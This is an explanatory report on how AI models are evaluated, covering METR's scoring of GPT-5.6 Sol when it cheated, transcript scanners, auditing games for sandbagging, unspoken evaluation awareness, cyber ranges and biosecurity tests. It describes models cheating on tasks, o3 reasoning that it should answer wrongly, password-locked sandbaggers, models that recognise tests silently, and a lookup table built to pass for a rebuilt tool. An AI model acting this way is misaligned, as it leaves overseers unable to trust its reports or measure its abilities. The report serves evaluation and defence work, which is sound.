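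When evaluators count cheating as failure, they measure how long a task the model completes by permitted means when it is free to choose its methods. This suits a company that wants to rely on the model's work, but the result combines ability with willingness to follow the rules. A model that could have solved a task properly gets no credit if it took a shortcut, so the figure may understate its ability. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. That ranking may partly reflect how often each model cheats.

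An evaluation that counts cheating as success measures a model's ability to pass by any means. This ability is somewhat relevant to cyber misuse, because finding unintended ways into a system is a useful skill for an attacker. It is much less relevant to software engineering, because a programmer writing something new has no hidden answer to find.

Discarding the cheated attempts gives a measure of how well the model does when it does not cheat. Using that to estimate its overall ability assumes that it would have done equally well on the discarded attempts. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding those attempts removes likely failures and makes the estimate too high. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which helps to explain why the upper end of the interval is nearly 900 times the lower end.

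In the invented example, the model's success rate without cheating would be between 30% and 70%, depending on how many of the four cheated tasks it could have solved properly. Rescoring the same attempts cannot narrow that range, so the testers would have to close the loopholes and run those tasks again.

METR considers none of its three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

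### From transcripts to a corrected score

METR could compare these scoring rules only because it had looked for cheating. Agent tests produce far more transcripts than people can read. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to combine human reading with automated searches. Its authors include staff from UK AISI, CAISI and METR.

Reviewers start by reading a sample of runs themselves. A random sample shows them what a typical run looks like. They can add runs more likely to contain a problem, such as successes in very few steps, runs that hit a token limit, or cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. They use what they learn to turn a vague question, such as whether the test worked, into specific signs that software can look for.

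They then build a scanner, which may be a simple keyword search or an AI model with grading instructions. Dubois and colleagues tried this on Cybench after a model scored unexpectedly low. They read a few transcripts, which suggested that refusals were the cause. A search for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals because the models worded them in many ways, so the researchers switched to an AI scanner with four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.

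CAISI used a similar method to find cheating, with a panel of AI reviewers described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Each reviewer receives the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of cheating types with examples, then rates its confidence in each suspected case from 1 to 10. An average rating of at least 5 counts as a detection. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with oversensitive reviewers, because people can discard false alarms but will not see cases the reviewers miss.

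People next label runs themselves, ideally without seeing the scanner's answers, and compare their labels with the scanner's. They need to include runs it didn't flag. Suppose a scanner flags 100 of 1,000 runs for cheating and people confirm 80 of them, so at least 8% of runs involved cheating. The testers then read a random 100 of the 900 unflagged runs and find two more cases. That suggests the scanner missed about 18 cases among the 900, for a total rate of 9.8%. The sample is small, so the number missed could be from 2 to 63, and the total rate from about 8% to 14%.

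Dubois and colleagues checked their refusal scanner on 400 runs, and it chose the right category from the four 99% of the time. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, so scanners for subtler behaviour may do worse. The paper lists the best way to detect evaluation awareness in transcripts as an open question.

Finally, the testers correct the score. CAISI suggests discarding cheated runs when they are rare and automatically marking them as failures when they are common. The choice hardly matters when cheating is rare, but METR's results show how much it can matter when cheating is common. Testers can also correct a score upwards. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a scoring bug that had led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on one set of tasks.

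Testers can use the same findings to fix the test. CAISI decided to run its coding tests offline and to limit cyber agents to installing software and visiting approved websites. It also rewrote some instructions. Its old CVE-Bench prompt forbade models from looking up any further information, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the target's source code, as a human researcher often would. Such a strict rule could prevent cheating but make the model look less capable than it is.

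Longer runs make these behaviours harder to detect. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool, released by UK AISI, that summarises an agent's activities and links each part of the summary to the original transcript so that reviewers can check it.

### Detecting deliberate underperformance

A deliberate failure can look exactly like a genuine one, so transcripts reveal sandbagging mainly when the model writes down its plan. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and that it should answer incorrectly. In another case, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly. These examples show that a model can come up with this strategy, but they don't show how often models use it in ordinary tests.

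UK AISI's auditing game tested whether investigators could find sandbagging without such a clue. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. It trained two to do badly on some tests unless given a password, as in *The Elicitation Game*. Giving the password proved that the ability was still there. The other three performed normally, but the team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

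The investigators had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them. They classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. They then had another 80 hours, with training allowed, and classified two correctly, the same number they would have got right by calling every model a sandbagger.

Taylor and colleagues assessed ten methods, some only after the game, when they already knew the answers. The methods that relied on the models' outputs, such as reading transcripts and changing prompts, were unreliable. The sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked natural. Methods that examined the models' internal activations were more promising. One of these used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise a pattern in the activations. Probes correctly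 pointed to deception in one sandbagger, but some of the honest models' odd habits caused false alarms.

Further training worked best. Both sandbaggers performed at full ability after training on a single correct example from the test in question. Training on examples from other tests did not work, nor did training the models not to refuse. But training on the single example also improved some honest models, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

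In a capability test, an official can use the higher score without knowing why the first one was low. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a precaution for now. Testers need permission to train the model. They also need at least one correct solution, which may be hard to provide for a task that no expert has solved.

The result may not apply to models that start sandbagging on their own. Such models might hide an ability more thoroughly than a password does, or they might reveal their sandbagging by writing out their reasoning about it. Both sandbagging models came from the same base model, and the tests had clear right answers. With so few models and only one team of investigators, Taylor and colleagues could not estimate how often each method would fail in general.

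### When a model recognises a test without saying so

Evaluation awareness is a particular problem for propensity tests. The speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, recalls first seeing unprompted signs of it in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In perhaps 1% or 2% of cases, the model wrote that it might be in a test. Developers now often measure awareness by having another AI model search the tested model's written reasoning for such statements.

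A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AISI's results for two versions of Claude. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than Opus 4.5 (2.3% of cases against 11.0%), but identified the test more often when asked after the interaction (45.5% against 12.5%). *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a preview version of Opus 4.5 made fewer unprompted remarks about being tested, yet could tell tests from real use when asked.

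How often models recognise a test while taking it is still unknown. Counting their remarks about being tested misses cases where a model recognises the test but doesn't say so. Asking a model afterwards may introduce the idea when it had played no part before, and the model could also answer falsely. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore measures recognising a test, saying so and acting on it separately.

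Researchers have also searched models' internal activations for signs that the models recognise tests without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used probes to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages in six open-weight models. The best probe for each model scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test questions contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's score for a question barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The models may have recognised tests silently, but the probes may also have picked up other differences between benchmark questions and ordinary messages.

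To check such methods against a visible sign of awareness, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open-weight model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it took a prompt to be a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They tried three families of methods for reading the model's activations, including ten probes, but none reliably predicted when the symbol would appear. The symbol is an imperfect label, since it appeared in up to 15% of answers to real users' messages in the unsteered runs, although some of those users may have been testing the model. Even so, the experiment gives testers little reason to trust a probe when it detects no awareness.

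Awareness of being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence for such changes is also mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which altering a model's awareness changed its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. Another study they cite found that adding or removing remarks about being tested had little effect on the answers of open-weight models. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model so often remarked on being tested.

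A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly weaken a reassuring result. Suppose a model works as a research assistant in 500 simulated projects and never sabotages one. If it behaves the same way in real use, testers can be 95% confident that its sabotage rate is below about 0.6%. But if it never sabotages a project when it recognises a test, only the runs in which it did not recognise the test provide evidence about real use. If it recognised the test in 45.5% of runs, about 272 remain and the upper limit rises to 1.1%. If it recognised the test in 95% of runs, only 25 remain and the limit is about 11%. If it recognised the test in every run, the results provide no evidence about how it behaves when it believes its actions are real.

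Testers can make a model less likely to recognise a test by removing obvious clues. Dubois and colleagues mention a benchmark of harmful tasks whose error messages showed a file path containing the word "benchmark". Researchers noticed this only later. But if a model then makes fewer remarks about being tested, testers still cannot tell whether it has stopped recognising the tests or only stopped mentioning them.

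METR applied similar reasoning to GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured that the model's misconduct was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model showed much less misconduct, METR could become more concerned, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that testing before release cannot rule this out, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

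## Measuring cyber misuse

Cyber-attacks are the easiest form of misuse to test because a program can check whether an attack has worked, by confirming that the agent found a hidden string or took control of a certain machine. Nobody has to judge whether a written answer would have helped. The target can run the same software as a real firm, inside a sealed-off network where the attack does no harm. Testers can reset the network and run the attack again.

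The results are still hard to turn into an estimate of risk. For the accountancy firm, the chance that an attacker using a model steals the client files is roughly

P(theft) = P(gets into the network) × P(completes the attack from there) × P(nobody stops it in time)

A cyber range mostly measures how often a model can complete an attack once the attacker is inside a network. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker gets into one firm in ten, the model completes 60% of attacks from there, and defenders fail to stop one attack in five. The chance of theft is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 1.2%. That is low for any one firm, but an attacker who used the model against 1,000 such firms could expect to steal from 12 of them. Current tests give little information about how often attackers get in or how often defenders fail to stop them, and none about how many firms attackers will try.

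### Single-skill tasks and exploit benchmarks

UK AISI's narrow suite has 96 self-contained capture-the-flag tasks. They cover skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws, attacking websites, breaking codes and working out what a program does without its source code. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts the tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need. A data analyst with little security knowledge could do the easiest tasks. The next three levels require, in order, an apprentice with one to three years in the field, a practitioner with three to ten, and an expert with more than ten.

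Models have moved up these levels quickly. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that models' success rate on apprentice tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, the year a model first completed an expert task. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The expert level is small, though, with only eight of the 70 tasks in the version of the suite that UK AISI uses for comparisons over time.

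Each task tests a specific skill on a target the testers have already chosen. That makes failures fairly easy to interpret, but a real attack can take dozens of steps across several machines. A model with all the separate skills may still lose track of what it has found, or use up its whole budget on a machine that doesn't advance the attack.

Exploit-development benchmarks test one of these skills in more depth. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit. According to TechInformed, progress is measured on a scale of 16 capabilities, from reaching the vulnerable code to running any code the attacker likes, the most severe outcome.

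This partial credit gives testers some warning before a model first succeeds, but it makes the percentage easy to misread. A model can score 32% without producing an exploit that runs an attacker's code. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model can find the flaw, choose a victim or get the exploit to the victim's machine. All 41 flaws are in one program, so a high score is weak evidence about whether the model could attack the accountancy firm's server.

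ExploitBench is already saturated. *GPT-6 Astra Scored 100% on an AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 100%.

### Cyber time horizons

UK AISI also uses the narrow suite to calculate time horizons. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate how long the rest would take. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports horizons for an 80% success rate, with 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

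In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when models that reason in writing before answering appeared. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the earlier rate and 94 minutes at the later one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. UK AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

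The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months does not depend heavily on any one model. When UK AISI left out each model in turn, the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. UK AISI's own tasks are a weaker point, because only six take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and UK AISI has few human timings for any of the six.

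Those six tasks have become too easy. Mythos Preview solved all of them on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once UK AISI removed the token cap. An 80% horizon is the point where a model's success rate falls to 80%, so testers cannot locate it if the rate never falls that far. Without the cap, UK AISI could not calculate horizons for the newest models. It therefore keeps the cap, although it knows that the cap understates what these models can do. Its experiments with larger budgets showed that the cap also understates how fast they are improving.

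A horizon also measures the length of tasks rather than their danger. An attacker may have no use for a ten-hour cryptography puzzle, but a ten-minute task could be enough to break into the accountancy firm's server.

### The Last Ones

UK AISI built cyber ranges to test whether a model can combine the separate skills. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, which McFadyen and colleagues group into nine milestones, and ends with the theft of protected data. It would take an expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether it could break in from outside.

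Counting steps let UK AISI track progress before any model had completed all 32. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. The other seven attempts must therefore have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Later steps also take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed points out, so 22 of 32 steps is probably less than 69% of the work.

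Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. The simplest formula for a margin of error works badly with so few runs, so statisticians often use the Wilson interval instead:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the interval is (0.3 + 0.192 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or roughly 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it is (0.6 + 0.192 ± 0.359) / 1.384, or roughly 31% to 83%.

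| Reported | Model | Attempts completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| July 2026 | The most reliable closed model | 7 of 10 | 40–89% |

The newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, appears to have doubled the success rate between April and May, but the difference could be due to chance. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, ten attempts at each would produce a gap of three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Cooling Tower, a range that simulates a network controlling industrial equipment, provides further evidence that the newer version was better. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, the first completions by any model,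 while the earlier version never completed it.

A failure on Cooling Tower is also easy to misinterpret. The earlier version got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its score of zero was not evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

The intervals in the table apply only to this one network. More attempts would narrow them, but UK AISI would need more cyber ranges to learn how the same model performs on other networks.

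By July the leading US models averaged 28.5 steps. According to The Decoder, the models that came close to finishing on average were GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5. UK AISI had warned in April that cyber ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models.

### The open-weight lag

The Last Ones remained useful for measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and its developer can't withdraw it or monitor how people use it. The lag is therefore roughly how long defenders have to prepare before a capability becomes available without safeguards.

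UK AISI estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding a closed model with similar scores and counting the months between the two release dates. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, performed about as well on the narrow tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In July UK AISI reported a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

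The underlying results vary more than that range suggests. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model five months older on the narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones, a cyber range, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model even when it came out. By that measure, DeepSeek lagged by more than seven months. UK AISI gives cyber range results less weight because it has few ranges. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long task going.

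The estimate also describes the past lag. When UK AISI made it, no open-weight model it had tested had matched the jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April, and the institute did not claim that the next open-weight models would match it on the same schedule. The tests covered only cyber tasks, so the lag may differ in biology or persuasion.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. A week after the release, the British and American institutes jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they updated in August. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place.

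| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited to run arbitrary code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Step reached on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks, but well behind the leading US models. It completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, within the usual limit of 100 million tokens. Four closed models had done so before it, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

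Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which is enough to show that it can. The other nine attempts averaged about 15 steps. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The ten attempts are poor evidence of how often it would succeed, since the interval for its success rate runs from 2% to 40%.

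Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks during the tests. The institutes turned off the system-level safeguards that the US models have in their public versions, so the scores compare the models' abilities rather than what an ordinary subscriber could get them to do. A criminal who cannot get past a US model's safeguards may find Kimi K3 more useful, even though it is less capable.

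The test set-up may have understated Kimi K3's cyber ability. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only some of their cyber tests. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. UK AISI had also said that month that its usual set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because the institute does not tune prompts or tools for them. If the institutes treated Kimi K3 the same way, its scores are probably too low. Moonshot has since published the weights, so anyone can now train the model further on cyber tasks.

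On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code, while the US models did so on about half the flaws. Better prompts would have to make an enormous difference to close that gap. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3's average was closest to that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. That is consistent with UK AISI's estimate of the lag.

Kimi K3 does better on general benchmarks than on these cyber tests. The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, may explain the gap. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, has accused Kimi's developer, Moonshot, of doing this with an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so the copied answers would include little such help. This explanation is speculative and rests on a disputed allegation, but whatever the cause, the uneven scores are a reason not to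 infer cyber ability from general ability.

### A range without a planted route

The Last Ones was built with a route from start to finish, which an agent will find if it explores patiently. A real network may have no such route, or one that nobody knows about. UK AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the US security company SpecterOps. It simulates a firm doing sensitive commercial research, and has stronger security controls and no planted route. The agent's goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

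UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest cybersecurity simulation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, it announced that two had. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its uninterrupted runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The 95% interval for 12 successes out of 12 is 76% to 100%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the generations.

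UK AISI saw the models go beyond known techniques by forming hypotheses about the protected systems, designing experiments to test those hypotheses and building their own tools, which it had not seen on earlier ranges.

The test was easier than UK AISI had intended because a configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits. The range's machines had automatic protection, but no security team or AI system responded to alerts. UK AISI had turned off one of Windows' main security features because it worked badly in the simulation. The software was missing updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, had no real users or ageing equipment, and did not use the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

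UK AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is reasonable for the network as tested, since better tools, larger budgets or human guidance could only have helped. But the results may not be a floor for the network UK AISI meant to build, because nobody knows how often the models would have succeeded without the configuration error. UK AISI plans to correct the error and to test models from both outside and inside the network.

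Testers should also list the protections they mean by "hardened", because OpenAI uses the word in defining its most severe level of cyber risk. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not successfully attack any "fully hardened" ones. Irregular and UK AISI used different targets, so both results can be right.

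### Defenders and detection

None of UK AISI's published range results involves a defender who fights back, and The Last Ones has no penalty for setting off alarms. This matters more in a long attack than in a short one. If each step carries an independent chance d that defenders notice and stop the attacker, the chance of finishing s steps is

P(finishes unnoticed) = (1 − d)^s

If a model had a 5% chance of being detected and stopped at each of 32 steps, it would finish only 19% of the time, even if it never made a mistake. With a 10% chance at each step, it would finish about 3% of the time. Real steps are not all equally likely to be detected, and a model could learn to avoid the riskier ones, but even a modest detection rate could greatly lower the score.

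Defenders also have to respond in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The thirty-person accountancy firm may have no one who reads alerts. If a firm's only technician reads them the next morning, the attack is over before anyone acts on it.

Irregular's results suggest that models have improved less at avoiding detection than at other skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Irregular's single-skill tests of network attacks and of finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52% on evasion, against 51% for the older model. These tests were separate from the ranges, so they do not show how much detection would have slowed the model on Zero Energy.

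Testers could measure this by running the same range with and without a defender and comparing the success rates. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) uses this design. In one set of exercises, its attacking agent completed both scenarios when there was no defender. With undefended scores that high, only the defended runs could show differences between strong attackers.

### Attackers, costs and real targets

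The ranges test a model working alone with tools that specialists have set up. UK AISI did not measure how much the models it tested on Zero Energy would help a human attacker. The novice in the accountancy example would have to obtain a model without working safeguards, connect it to suitable tools and get it into the firm's network. An experienced criminal could do all this and also redirect the model when it got stuck. The same range result may therefore overstate the danger from the novice and understate that from the criminal.

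Cost is easier to measure. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429 per success. On The Last Ones, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek did not get far, so the cheapest run is not necessarily the best value. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices and exclude the attacker's time, but they suggest computing costs would not deter many criminals.

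Real networks can be more or less secure than the ranges used for testing. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review Zero Energy's security design. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the results did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the simulated network may also be more secure than many real ones. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. He also estimated that open-weight models lag 4 to 6 months behind the leading models, and expected open models with similar abilities during 2027.

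Evidence from real attacks is harder to interpret. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release did not lead to a catastrophe. This counts against the most alarming predictions, but it is weaker evidence about what the model can do, because safeguards may have blocked attackers, or attackers may not have learned to use it yet. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but the term "AI-assisted" does not establish whether the attacks would have failed without AI.

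Attack scores also leave out the benefit to defenders, who can use the same skills to find and repair flaws. UK AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute used leading models to look for configuration errors in its own research platform. Anthropic gave software companies access to Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in their products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

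A higher score could therefore lead to more break-ins or fewer, depending on who gets the model first and how quickly firms install the fixes. Testers could compare how long defenders with a model take to find and fix a flaw with how long an attacker takes to exploit it. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days. Faster fixes from software companies will not protect the accountancy firm, which goes a year without updating its server.

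## Measuring chemical and biological misuse

Evaluators can't safely run a direct test of whether an AI model helps people make a biological weapon. Such a test would ask novices to make a dangerous pathogen, some with the model and some without, and count how many succeeded, but every success would produce a dangerous pathogen. By contrast, UK AISI can run a whole cyber-attack on a simulated company network and then reset the machines.

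Evaluators use substitutes for real chemical or biological misuse. The cheapest is a written question, and the closest to the real activity is a trial in which people do harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills.

| Substitute | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | The model knows what specialists know | Whether anyone could turn the answers into a working experiment |
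| Long-form plans | The model can write out a complete procedure | Whether the reader could carry it out |
| Troubleshooting questions | The model can diagnose a fault that someone has described or photographed | Whether a novice would notice the fault and describe it well |
| Agents using biological software | The model can do the computer part of the work | Whether the resulting design works outside the computer |
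| Trials of harmless laboratory work | People achieve more in a laboratory with the model than without it | Whether they would do so with dangerous material, in secret and without a supplied laboratory |

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, suggest a way to check such substitutes. Researchers would describe each task on a common set of dimensions and measure how well results on one task predict results on similar ones. They would use a substitute only if it predicted well enough, for example by explaining more than a quarter of the variation, which is a modest standard. They would still have to rely on argument, not measurement, for the last step from a harmless task to a dangerous one.

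### Questions, plans and troubleshooting

UK AISI has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one for biology and one for chemistry. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, models first beat that score in early 2024 and have since exceeded it by up to 60% in relative terms, which puts the best model at about 61%.

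Long-form tasks require a model to write a protocol, which is a set of detailed instructions for an entire laboratory procedure. UK AISI rates each protocol's feasibility on a ten-point scale rather than by its share of correct steps, because a single missing step can make a protocol fail. A score below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing. An autograder made up of two AI models assigns the scores. To check the scale, UK AISI had some of the protocols tried in a real laboratory. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024.

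The laboratory check is valuable because it compares a protocol's score with the result of carrying it out. It is most informative when it includes low-scoring protocols, because testers otherwise cannot tell whether any of those would have worked. The result also depends on who does the work, since a trained scientist may unknowingly fill a gap in the instructions that would stop a novice.

UK AISI also asked people without scientific training to write protocols for recovering a virus, a standard but difficult procedure. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high with an AI model as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the increase in the success rate depends on how often the internet group succeeded. If 10% of that group had succeeded, the rate with a model would be 34%, or 3.4 times as high.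 If half had succeeded, it would be 82%, or 1.6 times as high.

Troubleshooting questions ask about experiments that have gone wrong. Experts scored 44% on the biology questions, while the best models score about 83%. Some questions include a picture, such as a dish of bacterial colonies, and ask for the kind of advice a novice would want. Models first outperformed experts on these picture questions in mid-2025. But the question writer had already noticed the problem, taken a usable photograph and asked about the right thing, which a novice working alone might not do.

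UK AISI reports that, in its own studies, novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model to help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Both findings suggest that the model's advice was useful, but the second could also arise because determined people ask more questions and work more carefully.

### Agents and specialist biological tools

Specialist models trained on biological data, such as those that predict the shape of a protein, are a concern alongside chatbots. According to Righetti, Lukosiute and Black in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, the field at first expected language models to "raise the floor" by giving novices access to expert knowledge, and specialist models to "raise the ceiling" for experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that a specialist model cannot refuse a harmful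 request because it cannot detect the user's intent. Developers who worry about misuse therefore restrict who can use the tool, or keep its code and internal parameters private.

Coding agents blur this division because they can run specialist tools for someone who does not understand them, and perhaps build new ones. UK AISI tested part of this ability with plasmids, small circles of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. Given general instructions, agents could find the necessary sequences in online databases. As of late 2025, they still struggled to design a whole plasmid, making errors such as joining the pieces in the wrong order.

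In October 2026 UK AISI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reported on whether agents could rebuild published tools. Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, gave four agents the training data for three tools, 12 hours on a single graphics processor and no internet access. The agents saw either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing each tool. Each agent made three attempts for each tool under each condition, 72 in all. The researchers divided the rebuilt tool's score on one chosen measure by the original tool's score.

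| Tool | What the rebuilt version had to do | Average score with the full paper, relative to the original | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed-source molecular design tool | Generate chemically valid molecules | 99–101% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN | Propose a protein sequence for a given shape | 77–110% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3 | Generate new protein shapes | 0–23%, leaving out GPT-5.6 Sol | $31.24 |

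GPT-5.6 Sol built a lookup table that appeared to match RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three tools, with an average of about 100%. The researchers compared its "new" proteins with a public database and found that between 86% and 98% were almost identical to known ones. Claude Opus 5 twice reached about 60%, but nearly all its proteins in those attempts lacked a basic structural element that was present in 98 of the 100 proteins from the original tool. Muthupandiyan and colleagues therefore do not count any attempt as a clear success.

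The failure on RFdiffusion3 is weak evidence that agents lack the ability, because the tool's own published training code scored zero under the same 12-hour limit. An agent with a week and several processors might do much better.

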